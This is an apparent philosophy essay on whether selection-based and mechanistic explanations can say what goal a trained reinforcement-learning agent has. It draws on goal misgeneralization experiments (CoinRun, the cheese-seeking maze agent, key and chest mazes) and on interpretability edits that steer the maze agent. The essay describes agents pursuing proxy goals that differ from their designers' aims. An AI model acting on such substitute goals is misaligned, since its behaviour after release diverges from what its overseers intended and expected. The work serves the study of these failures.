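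An answer about *development* would describe the order of changes during training. Researchers can save copies of the network as it trains and find out, for example, whether it started heading for the corner before or after it could find its way round walls. A songbird's species evolved the ability to learn songs, and then the bird learned one. The mouse, however, began with random parameters, and a single run of training both built its abilities and selected among its behaviours. Rahwan and colleagues count learning from reward as development, whereas Garson counts trial and error as a selection process. A selection explanation of the mouse therefore belongs partly under development, which biologists usually class with the "how" questions.

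A selection explanation seems best suited to the question of *survival value*: the mouse goes to the corner because moves towards it led to reward. The analogy is loose because the network doesn't survive or reproduce by going to the corner, and once engineers have frozen its parameters, a wasted trip does it no harm. Rahwan and colleagues look instead at which machines people keep and copy. Trading programs that make money spread as their developers change jobs or rivals imitate them. Researchers have kept copies of the mouse that doesn't fetch the cheese because they find its failure interesting, although a machine that fails at its task would be expected to die out.

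The question about *evolution* concerns ancestry. The human hand evolved from the fin of a fish, which explains some of its internal structure even though it is no longer a fin. The mouse's network also has an inherited design, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. This is partly why researchers found grids inside it that line up with the maze. But engineers can combine ideas from any number of earlier networks, and a single software update can spread a change to millions of machines. Engineers also choose designs for a reason, while Mayr insisted that natural selection has no purpose.

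The four questions are still useful as a checklist. They overlap for animals too, and Taborsky (2014) notes that Tinbergen regarded his classification as pragmatic rather than logical. Applying the questions to the mouse shows that "because of its training" can answer more than one of them.

### One theory per field, or several in each?

A *function pluralist* thinks that biologists use the word "function" in more than one sense, so more than one theory of function can be correct. Many philosophers accept both selected effects and causal roles but disagree about when each applies.

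In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson rejects what he calls *between-discipline* pluralism, the view that evolutionary biologists mean selected effects when they talk about functions, while physiologists, geneticists and neuroscientists mean causal roles. Its supporters point out that people in these other fields often discuss functions without mentioning selection. Ecologists even attribute functions to types of soil, which have no history of selection.

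Garson answers that a biologist can rely on selection without mentioning it. He takes an example from Karen Neander. Every human heart is slightly different and physiologists can't describe them all, so they describe a heart that works properly. Neander argues that the selected-effects theory is a very good way to make sense of "properly". Garson also thinks his opponents' idea of selection is too narrow. The body produces many different antibodies and then makes many more copies of any that fit an invading substance. This is selection within one lifetime, so immunologists can talk about selected effects without doing evolutionary biology. These replies don't help with soil, but Garson can say that soil has causal-role functions.

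Garson defends *within-discipline* pluralism and so expects to find both senses of "function" in every field, depending on the question. If someone attributes a function to explain why a thing is there, or to say that it is malfunctioning, Garson takes them to mean a selected effect. If they want to explain how a system works, they probably mean a causal role.

Research on neural networks is already divided in a way that would suit the view Garson rejects. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability, which mainly analyses trained networks, from developmental interpretability, which studies how training produces them. One could reserve the causal-role sense of "function" for the first field and the selected-effect sense for the second. Williams and colleagues give this some support when they describe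 mechanistic interpretability as the search for organised causal interactions among parts. The rule would also be convenient, because anyone reading mechanistic work on the function of a path channel would know that the word meant what the channel does now and implied nothing about why the network has it.

The problem with the between-discipline view is that people who take networks apart also want to know why the mechanisms they find are there. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability has generally concentrated on describing what networks have learned, and describes explaining how and why those mechanisms form as a rich opportunity. On the between-discipline view, that explanation is another field's job, while on Garson's view it is work that the people who found the mechanisms still have to do.

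The two claims need different evidence. Erasing a path channel and watching the agent fail shows what the channel contributes. To show that training kept the channel for this contribution, researchers would also have to erase it in copies saved during training and check that those copies earned less reward without it. Garson points out that a biologist making a claim about a selected effect might still study what the trait does today, because that is the most convenient way to find out what selection favoured. This shortcut should be fairly reliable for a frozen network in familiar situations, since the network has not changed since its last update. It is less reliable on an unfamiliar board, where a channel may have effects it never had in training.

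Using both senses of "function" in one field risks confusion. In 2012, the ENCODE project, a large study of human DNA, announced that over 80% of the human genome was functional. Critics said the project was using "function" far too liberally, and its members later defended themselves by saying that both causal roles and selected effects matter in molecular biology. Anyone claiming that 80% of a network's units are functional would also need to say which sense they meant, because almost any unit has some effect on the output.

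The two kinds of explanation can also help each other, a point that He and colleagues make about a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. The scheme distinguishes what a system does, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register adds, for example, but it could do so in decimal or binary, with gears or chips. Knowing what problem a system has to solve narrows down the procedures worth looking for, and knowing its parts rules out procedures they couldn't carry out. In the same way, someone who knows where the cheese was in training knows to look for a state that tracks the corner. If there is no such state, they have reason to reconsider what the training could have reinforced.

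### Goals ascribed from behaviour

People often say what an agent is trying to do without knowing how it was trained or how it works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how this can be legitimate in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, one works out what its circuits will do from their physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless for an ordinary move but right if the computer is unplugged. From the *design stance*, one assumes each part will do its job and predicts the move from the program. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes the computer has certain goals and information and will make the most rational move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for their opponents to predict from any but the intentional stance.

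The design stance is harder to apply to a trained network, because nobody assigned jobs to its parts. The account of the Sokoban agent's path channels is something like a design, but researchers had to recover it from the trained network. We can use the intentional stance without doing that work. Dennett imagines a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict that it will go to the cheese without knowing whether anyone has trained it in mazes.

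The same prediction would often be wrong about the computer mouse when the cheese is away from the corner. An observer could then reasonably say that the mouse's goal is the corner, but an observer who names a new goal after every surprise can fit any behaviour and predict nothing. The new goal is useful if it predicts new runs better than simpler explanations do, such as a habit of going up and right. We could test the two explanations in a maze where the only route to the top-right corner starts by going down and left. If the mouse takes this route, the goal predicts its behaviour better than the habit does. If it gets stuck in a dead end near the corner, the habit is the better description.

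People have long worried about this way of talking. *Position (2026)*, a paper on behavioural tests for AI, recounts how the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes studied animal minds by imagining what he would do in an animal's place. Conwy Lloyd Morgan responded with the rule that one shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Dennett can accept this rule as a warning about claims regarding what is inside the animal, because the intentional stance only requires that treating the animal as rational predicts what it does.

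For the same reason, we can ascribe a goal to a system without assuming a particular history. DQN and the mimic trained to copy it would make the same moves, so an opponent could ascribe the same goals to both, although Butlin counts only DQN as an agent. History can still give us a reason to expect the stance to work. Dennett says that if we landed on a planet whose inhabitants had evolved by natural selection, we could expect them to act in ways that usually help them survive, and start guessing their beliefs and desires from there. Training gives us a similar reason to expect the mouse to be competent, but our first guess about its goal may still be wrong, as its trips to the empty corner show.

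Ascribing goals to a network doesn't explain how it works. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes an essay in which Dennett separates the claim that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in behaviour from the claim that a pattern of roughly the same shape in the brain produces it. A person can accept the first claim and doubt the second. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* applies the distinction to a program that solves mazes. The program might use a good set of rules of thumb, or it might search systematically, following each path to its end before backing up to try another. The post conjectures that, under certain assumptions, agents that behave as if they have goals will also contain explicit goals and a process for pursuing them. Checking whether a particular agent does would require looking inside it.

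### What pluralism leaves unsettled

In a comment on that post, Adam Shimi objected that the two maze-solvers wouldn't really behave alike. They might match in every maze used for training and testing, but the difference between them matters because it could show up in a maze nobody has tried yet. If they matched in every possible maze, the difference would be irrelevant.

Keeping both explanations no longer removes the disagreement when they predict different behavior. Suppose researchers are about to put the cheese close to the mouse, on the opposite side of the maze from the usual corner. One reasons from the training that the mouse will go to the corner, because every rewarded run ended there and "go to the corner" seems easier to learn than "find the cheese". Another expects it to go to the cheese, because she has found internal states that track the cheese and has changed the mouse's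 moves by editing them. Both are answering the question of where the mouse will go first, rather than one answering a "why" question and the other a "how" question, so at least one of them is wrong.

The conflict is between the partial explanations that people actually have. A pluralist could correctly reply that two complete explanations would never conflict, since someone with the starting parameters, every maze in order, every random choice and the update rule could recompute the final network exactly and then run it. But a selection explanation leaves out nearly everything in such a record, and mechanistic explanations leave things out too, as even the detailed account of the Sokoban agent does.

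Another reply is that selection explanations were never meant to predict anything. Mayr would have had some sympathy with this, since he held that natural selection explains a great deal but can't be used to make reliable predictions. He noted that when breeders put separate lines of a species under the same selection pressure, the lines change at different rates and with different side effects, but he thought biologists could predict most chemical processes in the body very accurately. This reply gives up a lot, though, because Mallen and Shlegeris offer their behavioral selection model as a way to predict what AI systems will want, and an engineer deciding whether to release an agent needs to know what it will do.

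Mayr's pessimism may also not apply to trained agents. He reasoned partly that every evolutionary event is unique and that analysing an organism completely would destroy it. Researchers can repeat a training run from many starting points, and they can copy a network and examine it without damaging it. One of Mayr's own examples suggests how repetition could help. When experimenters put two species of flour beetle together in flour, one species always displaces the other. At 34 °C and 70% humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials. At 29 °C and the same humidity, it won 55 of 66. Someone who knew these results could predict the likely winner of the next trial without knowing how the beetles win.

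Training many maze agents in the same way could give similar odds. If 55 out of 66 networks went to the corner, it would be reasonable to bet that the next one would too. But researchers couldn't tell from the odds whether a particular network was one of the 11 exceptions. They might be able to tell by examining that network, if the parts they understood were the ones that mattered in the new maze.

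Evidence can decide which explanation better predicts what an agent will do outside its training distribution. The explanation that predicts less well could still be true. The mouse may well have acquired its habit because the corner led to reward, even if that fact is a poor guide to what it will do in a new maze. For a fair test, both sides have to commit to a prediction before anyone runs the agent, and the maze has to be one where they disagree, which rules out mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner, where both would be right.

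## Does training history fix which goal was selected?

To predict an agent's behaviour from its training, we have to say what the training selected. We can't tell from the mouse's rewarded runs whether it selected reaching the cheese or reaching the corner. The best-known example of this problem comes from CoinRun, a simpler game in which the agent runs from left to right.

### Running past the coin

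*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. Every level is different, but the character always starts at the far left and a single coin is always at the far right. Monsters, lava and other obstacles in between kill the character on contact. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward and ends the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels like these, with the coin, worth 10 points, next to the end wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

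An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, because the coin may lie on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. It ran past the coin instead of seeking it out.

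In training, moving right always meant moving towards a wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "move to the wall". The critic, the part of the agent that predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether the picture showed a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The same training run had therefore produced a policy, the part that chooses actions, that moved the agent right and a critic that gave high values to being near the wall.

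Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin when it was moved.

The same paper describes a maze game with keys and chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

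*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a computer-controlled partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and received one penalty after another, even though it could observe its recent rewards.

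These older experiments used small networks that each learned one game from scratch, so we can learn little about current systems from their failure rates. They are still useful for this question because we know exactly what earned reward in training and which features occurred together in training but not later.

### Why the rewards can't separate the two features

A toy policy shows what happens when the coin is always at the right-hand end. Suppose the policy chooses between a step right and a step left by giving each a score. A step towards the coin scores $w_c$, a step to the right scores $w_r$, and a step that does both scores the sum. The probability of going right is then

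$$P_{\text{coin right}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c+w_r)}}, \qquad P_{\text{coin left}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_r-w_c)}}$$

Only the first formula matters in training, because the coin is never on the left. If both weights start at zero, the policy initially goes right half the time. If it goes right, with an advantage of +1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the update raises both $w_c$ and $w_r$ by 0.25, and the probability of going right rises to 0.62. Every later update also changes the two weights by equal amounts, because the first formula contains only their sum.

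After enough training, each weight might be 2.5, and the agent would go right 99% of the time. If someone now puts the coin on the left, the second formula applies. It depends on the difference between the weights, which is still zero, so the agent would go each way half the time, as it would have before training.

The real agent wasn't undecided like this. We can reproduce its behaviour by supposing that the network registers direction three times as strongly as the coin, so that a step right scores $3w_r$. Each update then changes $w_r$ three times as much as $w_c$, and direction's share of the score grows nine times as fast. When the total reaches 5, direction contributes 4.5 and the coin 0.5. With the coin on the left, this agent goes right 98% of the time. The reward rule and the levels are the same as before, and only the network's sensitivity to direction relative to the coin has changed.

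Shah and colleagues point out that when two possible networks do equally well in training, which one we get depends on chance, such as the random initial parameters, and on the system's *inductive biases*, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to find first. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. Keys, for example, come up before chests do.

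A level with the coin on the left pushes the two weights in opposite directions. If both weights are 2.5 in the first version of the toy model, one successful step left raises $w_c$ to 2.75 and lowers $w_r$ to 2.25. This helps explain why a few unusual levels can make such a difference.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the problem more generally. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the true goal. Training on such a level can never discourage an agent from pursuing the substitute as well as possible. They also prove a result about training sets that contain a few distinguishing levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible average score training may stop. If scores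 run from 0 to 1 and

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then some policy counts as good enough in training and still pursues the substitute goal after release. The reason is simple. A policy that always pursues the substitute can lose at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so if these make up 1% of the total, it loses at most 0.01 on average.

The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not how likely training is to produce one. The 2% result in CoinRun suggests that training can do much better than the worst case. But Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had some of the right evidence and still learned too little from it. It had to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the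 monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though in training it had earned reward for apples and never for shields.

### What the frog detects

Philosophers were already arguing about this problem using the example of a frog. A leopard frog flicks out its tongue at any small dark thing that passes at a suitable distance and speed. It can't tell a fly from a pellet. Where frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies for the mechanism to keep frogs fed, so selection preserved it. (Frogs eat other things too, but philosophers usually ignore this for simplicity.) The function of the frog's detector might be to find flies, to find food, or to find small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the detector's function is to find flies, but not if it is to find small dark moving things.

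Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's snapping has the function of catching flies or of catching small dark moving things. If the two always occur together, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so we could describe the function either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this worries philosophers who want to use functions to explain what mental states are about. If what the frog's state is about depends on how we choose to describe its function, these philosophers haven't found a fact about the frog.

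The usual reply relies on Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a property and selection *for* it. In Sober's example, the balls that reach the bottom of a toy are both small and green. There is selection *of* small balls and *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness only. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes Sober's test, which is to imagine each property without the other. A small ball of another colour would still have reached the bottom, but a large green one wouldn't.

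The test works well when one of the properties has no effect. For instance, it shows that CoinRun's training didn't select for touching the wall, since a wall without a coin earned no points. The frog is a harder case because both properties had an effect. The frog got food by responding to small dark moving things. The encyclopedia gives Karen Neander's example of a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin and so improves its oxygen uptake. This lets the antelope live on higher ground, where it finds better pasture and becomes healthier. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

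The agent with the keys is in the same position. Picking up keys let it open chests, and opening chests earned reward, so training selected for both. Sober's distinction correctly rules out anything that accompanied reward without helping to produce it, but it doesn't determine whether this agent's goal is keys or chests.

Imagining different evolutionary histories can give a single answer, but one too general to tell agents apart. Some philosophers have used this method to argue that the frog's detector is for flies. If small dark moving things had been pellets, the detector wouldn't have evolved, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. But as Goode and Griffiths pointed out, the same reasoning can continue. If flies had done nothing for fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something that did, so the detector must be for "things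 that improve fitness", and so must every other detector in nature. For trained agents, the equivalent would be "whatever earns reward", which would give the coin agent, the mouse and the Sokoban agent the same goal.

Artiga thinks the imagined histories aren't a proper use of Sober's test. A small ball of a different colour would end up in the same place, but if we imagine flies without the proteins that frogs need, we also have to imagine different frogs. Those frogs might have evolved to hunt another animal with those proteins, but only if it wasn't too fast or poisonous. It seems odd that what today's frogs detect should depend on how fast some other animal is.

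Goode and Griffiths concluded that the frog's detector has several correct descriptions and that this is harmless. Someone studying the frog's nerves can say it detects small dark moving things, while an ecologist can say it detects flies. Artiga objects that what the frog represents would then depend on the researcher's interests. The view is also harder for an engineer to accept, because "coin" and "right-hand end" describe the training equally well but lead to different predictions when the coin moves.

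### Three answers, applied to the coin agent

On Ruth Millikan's account, the meaning of the frog's signal depends on the system that uses it, which is the one that catches prey. That system helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means that there is food there. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Nicholas Shea's theory gives a similar result because the food helps explain why the tendency to snap became established.

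Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, also applies this approach to a puzzle about rules from Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Their past answers don't settle whether the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 125 or 5. Their habits don't settle it either, because people have habits of making mistakes.

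Millikan's solution is that the person has a purpose, and that such purposes ultimately come from biology. Her simplest example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts passing females by turning at an angle that depends on how an image moves across his eye. He presumably doesn't represent this rule, and he will also chase pebbles and distant birds. But following the rule brought his ancestors to females, which helps explain why he has the mechanism that makes him follow it. He therefore has an unexpressed purpose of following the rule.

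The same approach suggests that the coin agent's function is to get coins, since heading right earned reward only when there was a coin to run into. An internal state that sends the agent towards an empty wall would then be mistaken, like the state of a frog that snaps at a pellet. But the hoverfly example suggests that going right can also be a purpose. Male hoverflies reached females by following the turning rule, and both following the rule and reaching females help explain why the mechanism spread. The agent likewise reached coins by going right, so Millikan's theory can count both going right and getting coins as purposes of its behaviour, and the two now conflict.

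The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to argue against Millikan's theory. A mutation lets the kimu see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at red things. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's internal state means "fewer snorf this way", and Millikan accepts this. Pietroski objected that the kimu might know nothing about snorf. If someone planted a red flag among a group of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it.

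In CoinRun, the agent heads right because training favoured doing so, and training favoured it because the coin was on the right. When the coin is moved elsewhere, the agent still heads right.

Neander's theory describes the kimu's state more naturally, as being about red. She argues that selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it. The frog's eyes and visual nerves respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, so the frog's visual state is about something small, dark and moving.

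On Neander's theory, the answer for CoinRun depends on what the network responded to during training. If the coin had no influence on the network's moves, training can't have selected the network for responding to coins. The evidence that the coin had no influence is good but not conclusive. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their trained agent missed it somewhat less often. The theory is about perception, so extending it to goals is a stretch. Still, it identifies a fact, missing from a list of rewards, that would help us choose between "coin" and "right".

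Fred Dretske held that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He worried about marine bacteria whose tiny magnets pull them towards magnetic north. In their home waters, this direction also leads down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets might have the function of indicating either safe mud or just the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a creature can definitely represent the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. In that case, no fixed list of nearer signals would fit its state equally well.

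The coin agent fails this requirement. During training it needed only one way to reach the coin, which was to go right, and after training it can't learn another because its parameters are frozen. Barry Loewer objected to Dretske that an animal stops learning when it dies, and the list of signals it used is then complete. For a frozen network, that list is complete before release. On this theory, the agent's training never gave it a definite goal of getting coins. An agent that had learned to find coins in many places and by many signs would come closer to having that goal.

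### Is the agent malfunctioning?

Suppose the agent has just run past a coin and reached the empty end of the level. If training gave it the function of getting coins, it isn't performing that function, and we might say it is malfunctioning. The selected-effects theory allows this, since a thing can have a function it is unable to perform.

But a heart that can't pump differs from the earlier hearts that could, whereas the agent has the same parameters as when training ended and is doing what it did then. It hasn't lost the ability to find a moved coin, because there is no sign that it ever had it. Calling this a "malfunction" wrongly suggests that we could fix the agent by restoring it to an earlier state.

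We could say instead that the agent is performing its function in an unsuitable environment, like Dretske's bacteria. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up towards it and die, although their own magnets are working perfectly. The agent's habit of going right is also working, and it got coins reliably until somebody moved them. This describes the situation better, but it is accurate only if the agent's function is to go right. If its function is to get coins, it is failing to perform it because conditions have changed.

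Someone who agrees with Neander might say that the agent's function was never to get coins, because it never responded to them. This is convincing about what guides the agent, but a selected-effects function is an effect, and a tendency can have useful effects that don't guide it. Going right earned reward only because it led the agent to touch coins. Similarly, the kimu's love of red can have the function of keeping them away from snorf, even if no kimu has ever thought about a snorf.

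The agent's tendency to go right could therefore have had the function of getting coins even if the agent itself never had coins as a goal. I consider the tendency and the agent separately because the evidence for each claim is different.

 The reward rule supports the first claim, and the runs past moved coins support the second.

### What the designers wanted

The agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. In the training levels, it also received a reward if and only if it reached the right-hand end. People usually say that the agent "was trained to get coins", and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls its goal correctly specified because of the first condition. The paper that introduced the game mentioned both the coin and its location, describing the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level".

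Suppose two designers use this game. One wants an agent that collects coins. The other wants an agent that can reach the end of any level, and this designer leaves the coin there because the game already gives points for it. They run the same program on the same levels and get the same network. When somebody moves the coin, the first designer has a case of goal misgeneralization, and the second has an agent that works. Training selected the same thing in both cases, even though the designers wanted different things.

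In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The researchers say that this is goal misgeneralization if the agent is supposed to collect lines rather than gems. A designer who wanted yellow things would be happy with the same agent, so whether it misgeneralized depends on what its designers wanted.

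Garson insists that a thing's function doesn't depend on anyone's values, goals or research interests. By that standard, "it was trained to get coins" describes what the designers hoped for, not the agent's function. Anyone who wants to make it a claim about selection has to point to something in the training itself.

### What the reward rule would have done

A defender of selection explanations can point to the reward rule. The rule is part of a program, so we can work out what reward it would have given in levels the agent never saw. The agent would have received 10 points for touching a coin in the middle of a level, and nothing for reaching the right-hand end without touching one. By Sober's test, training selected for touching coins, and reaching the end was only correlated with that.

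This is a strong reply, and it avoids Artiga's objection. We only have to move the coin, leave everything else alone and see whether the same action still earns reward. We don't have to imagine a different evolutionary history or a different agent. We can check by running the program, while biologists can rarely test their claims about selection so directly.

But the reply doesn't always give an answer. When the only object in training is a yellow line, the designers may never have decided what a red line or a yellow gem should earn. If people supply the rewards, there may be no written rule to consult. Even a written rule may give the wrong answer in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably distinguishes levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may not.

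A bigger problem is that the rewards the rule would give in unseen levels had no influence on the agent. Suppose another rule gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, whether or not a coin is there. In the original training levels, both rules give the same reward at the same moment. If we train one agent under each rule, with the same starting parameters and the same random choices, every update will be identical and so will the final networks. The defender has to say that training selected one agent for touching coins and the other for reaching the end, even though both will run past a coin that has been moved.

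From facts about the rule, we can predict that an agent that runs past the coin will earn nothing, and that the two identical networks would begin to differ if training continued with moved coins. But these facts aren't enough to predict what either network will do while its parameters stay frozen. That depends on which features of the level affect its moves, and those features can differ between two networks with the same record of rewards.

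## Does looking inside reveal the goal an agent learned?

Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents, and Mini and colleagues later examined the network of one of them to find out which features guide that agent. This is probably the most detailed study so far of an agent known to misgeneralize.

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen versions of the mouse, which differed in how far from the corner the cheese could be. Mini and colleagues chose the version trained on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese could be on any free square in the top-right 5×5 block. The mouse had to find the cheese within the block to earn reward, so reaching the corner wasn't always enough.

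### Cheese or corner

The researchers ran the mouse in 10,000 new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. In many of these mazes the mouse didn't have to choose between the cheese and the corner, because the cheese was on the way. That left 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the 5×5 block and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so calling it a corner-seeking mouse is an exaggeration.

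Its choices followed a pattern. The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was:

- farther from the top-right corner,
- more steps from the fork, or
- farther from the fork in a straight line.

A statistical model using these three distances predicted the mouse's choice correctly in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point. A model using six distances did slightly better, at 84.1%, but the researchers relied on these three because only their effects kept the same direction each time the data was split differently.

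It is surprising that straight-line distance should matter. A longer walk delays the reward, but how close the cheese looks makes no difference to the reward if the number of steps is the same. This influence, if it is real, probably comes from how the network processes the image. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), Peli Grietzer rechecked the analysis and found only weak evidence for it, but strong evidence for the other two influences. A fourth apparent influence, the distance from the fork to the corner, turned out to be a statistical artefact, which shows that explanations based on behaviour can also be wrong.

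The range of cheese positions in training also seems to have mattered. One of the other versions trained with the cheese always in the corner square, and another with it always in the top-right 2×2 block. Neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block. A little more variety may have been enough to make the mouse respond to cheese elsewhere, much as a few unusual levels changed the agent in CoinRun.

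### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network's activity about halfway through consists of 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that lines up roughly with the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the channels for mazes with the cheese in different places, and found 11 channels in which high values followed the cheese.

A channel could track the cheese without affecting where the mouse goes. To test this, the researchers ran the network on one maze, recorded the values in the 11 channels, and substituted them while the network processed another maze. If the channels affect the mouse only by carrying the cheese's location, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but should often change the mouse's move when it isn't.

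Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move at the fork 40% of the time. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed 11% of the time. Even a perfect result with the cheese elsewhere would be below 100%, because two locations can lie in the same direction from the fork. But if the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 11% should have been close to zero. They must also carry other information that affects the mouse's moves.

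In a further test, the researchers made similar swaps in 11 other channels chosen at random. They measured the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves across every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only when the researchers swapped the cheese-tracking channels, as they had predicted. But swapping those channels had a larger effect than swapping the others even when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues called the results "somewhat weaker than expected" under the hypothesis that the channels carried only the cheese's location. They suggested that the channels they picked might happen to have large effects on the mouse's moves. An average over the whole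 maze can also hide a large change at one important fork.

### Redirecting the mouse

The researchers then tried to choose where the mouse would go. They set one number in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to a high value, as if there were cheese at the matching place in the maze. They left the other 32,767 numbers at that stage unchanged, but the mouse often went to that place and ignored the real cheese.

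To measure how well this worked, they took the direct path from the start to a target square and calculated

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse takes the right step at each point. The formula gives a typical probability per step, not the chance of arriving, so that long and short paths are comparable. If every step has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9, but the chance of taking ten such steps in a row is about 0.35.

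In mazes 13 squares wide, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route between the mouse's starting point, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner, and they couldn't steer the mouse to some squares at all. One of the researchers guessed that, in the largest mazes, the edits could send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

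Mini and colleagues also tried a method that used all 128 channels. They subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activity as the mouse moved through the maze, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding the vector had no such effect. One possible reason is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network, whereas adding it supplies information the network already has. In support of this, a vector from one maze worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. But in a few mazes, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour.

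The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with an altered version whose open squares reached farther into the top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there.

### A goal or a belief?

In a comment on Mini and colleagues' account of the work, a reader asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. It might instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the pin marking a restaurant on a driver's map, the driver will go to a different place but will still want dinner.

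The reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever parts of the network attract the mouse to a location that depends on where the cheese is, and that any motivation must eventually consist of simpler operations that don't look like motivations. This seems right, but it doesn't show that channel 55 contains a represented goal. The channel represents a location rather than an outcome, and the mouse goes there because of how later layers use that information. If researchers could edit those layers so that the mouse avoided the cheese while channel 55 still tracked it correctly, they would have better evidence that they had found the goal.

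The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would give people much control over a more capable agent, because an agent with complicated plans might respond to a false belief in ways that are hard to predict. The researcher who replied agreed.

Mini and colleagues concluded that the mouse has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues. This fits the evidence better than saying it seeks reward or seeks the corner. A mouse that sought reward and understood what earned it would go to the cheese in every maze, since an empty corner earns nothing. A mouse that sought only the corner wouldn't turn away from it to get cheese, as this mouse did in most of the mazes with a fork.

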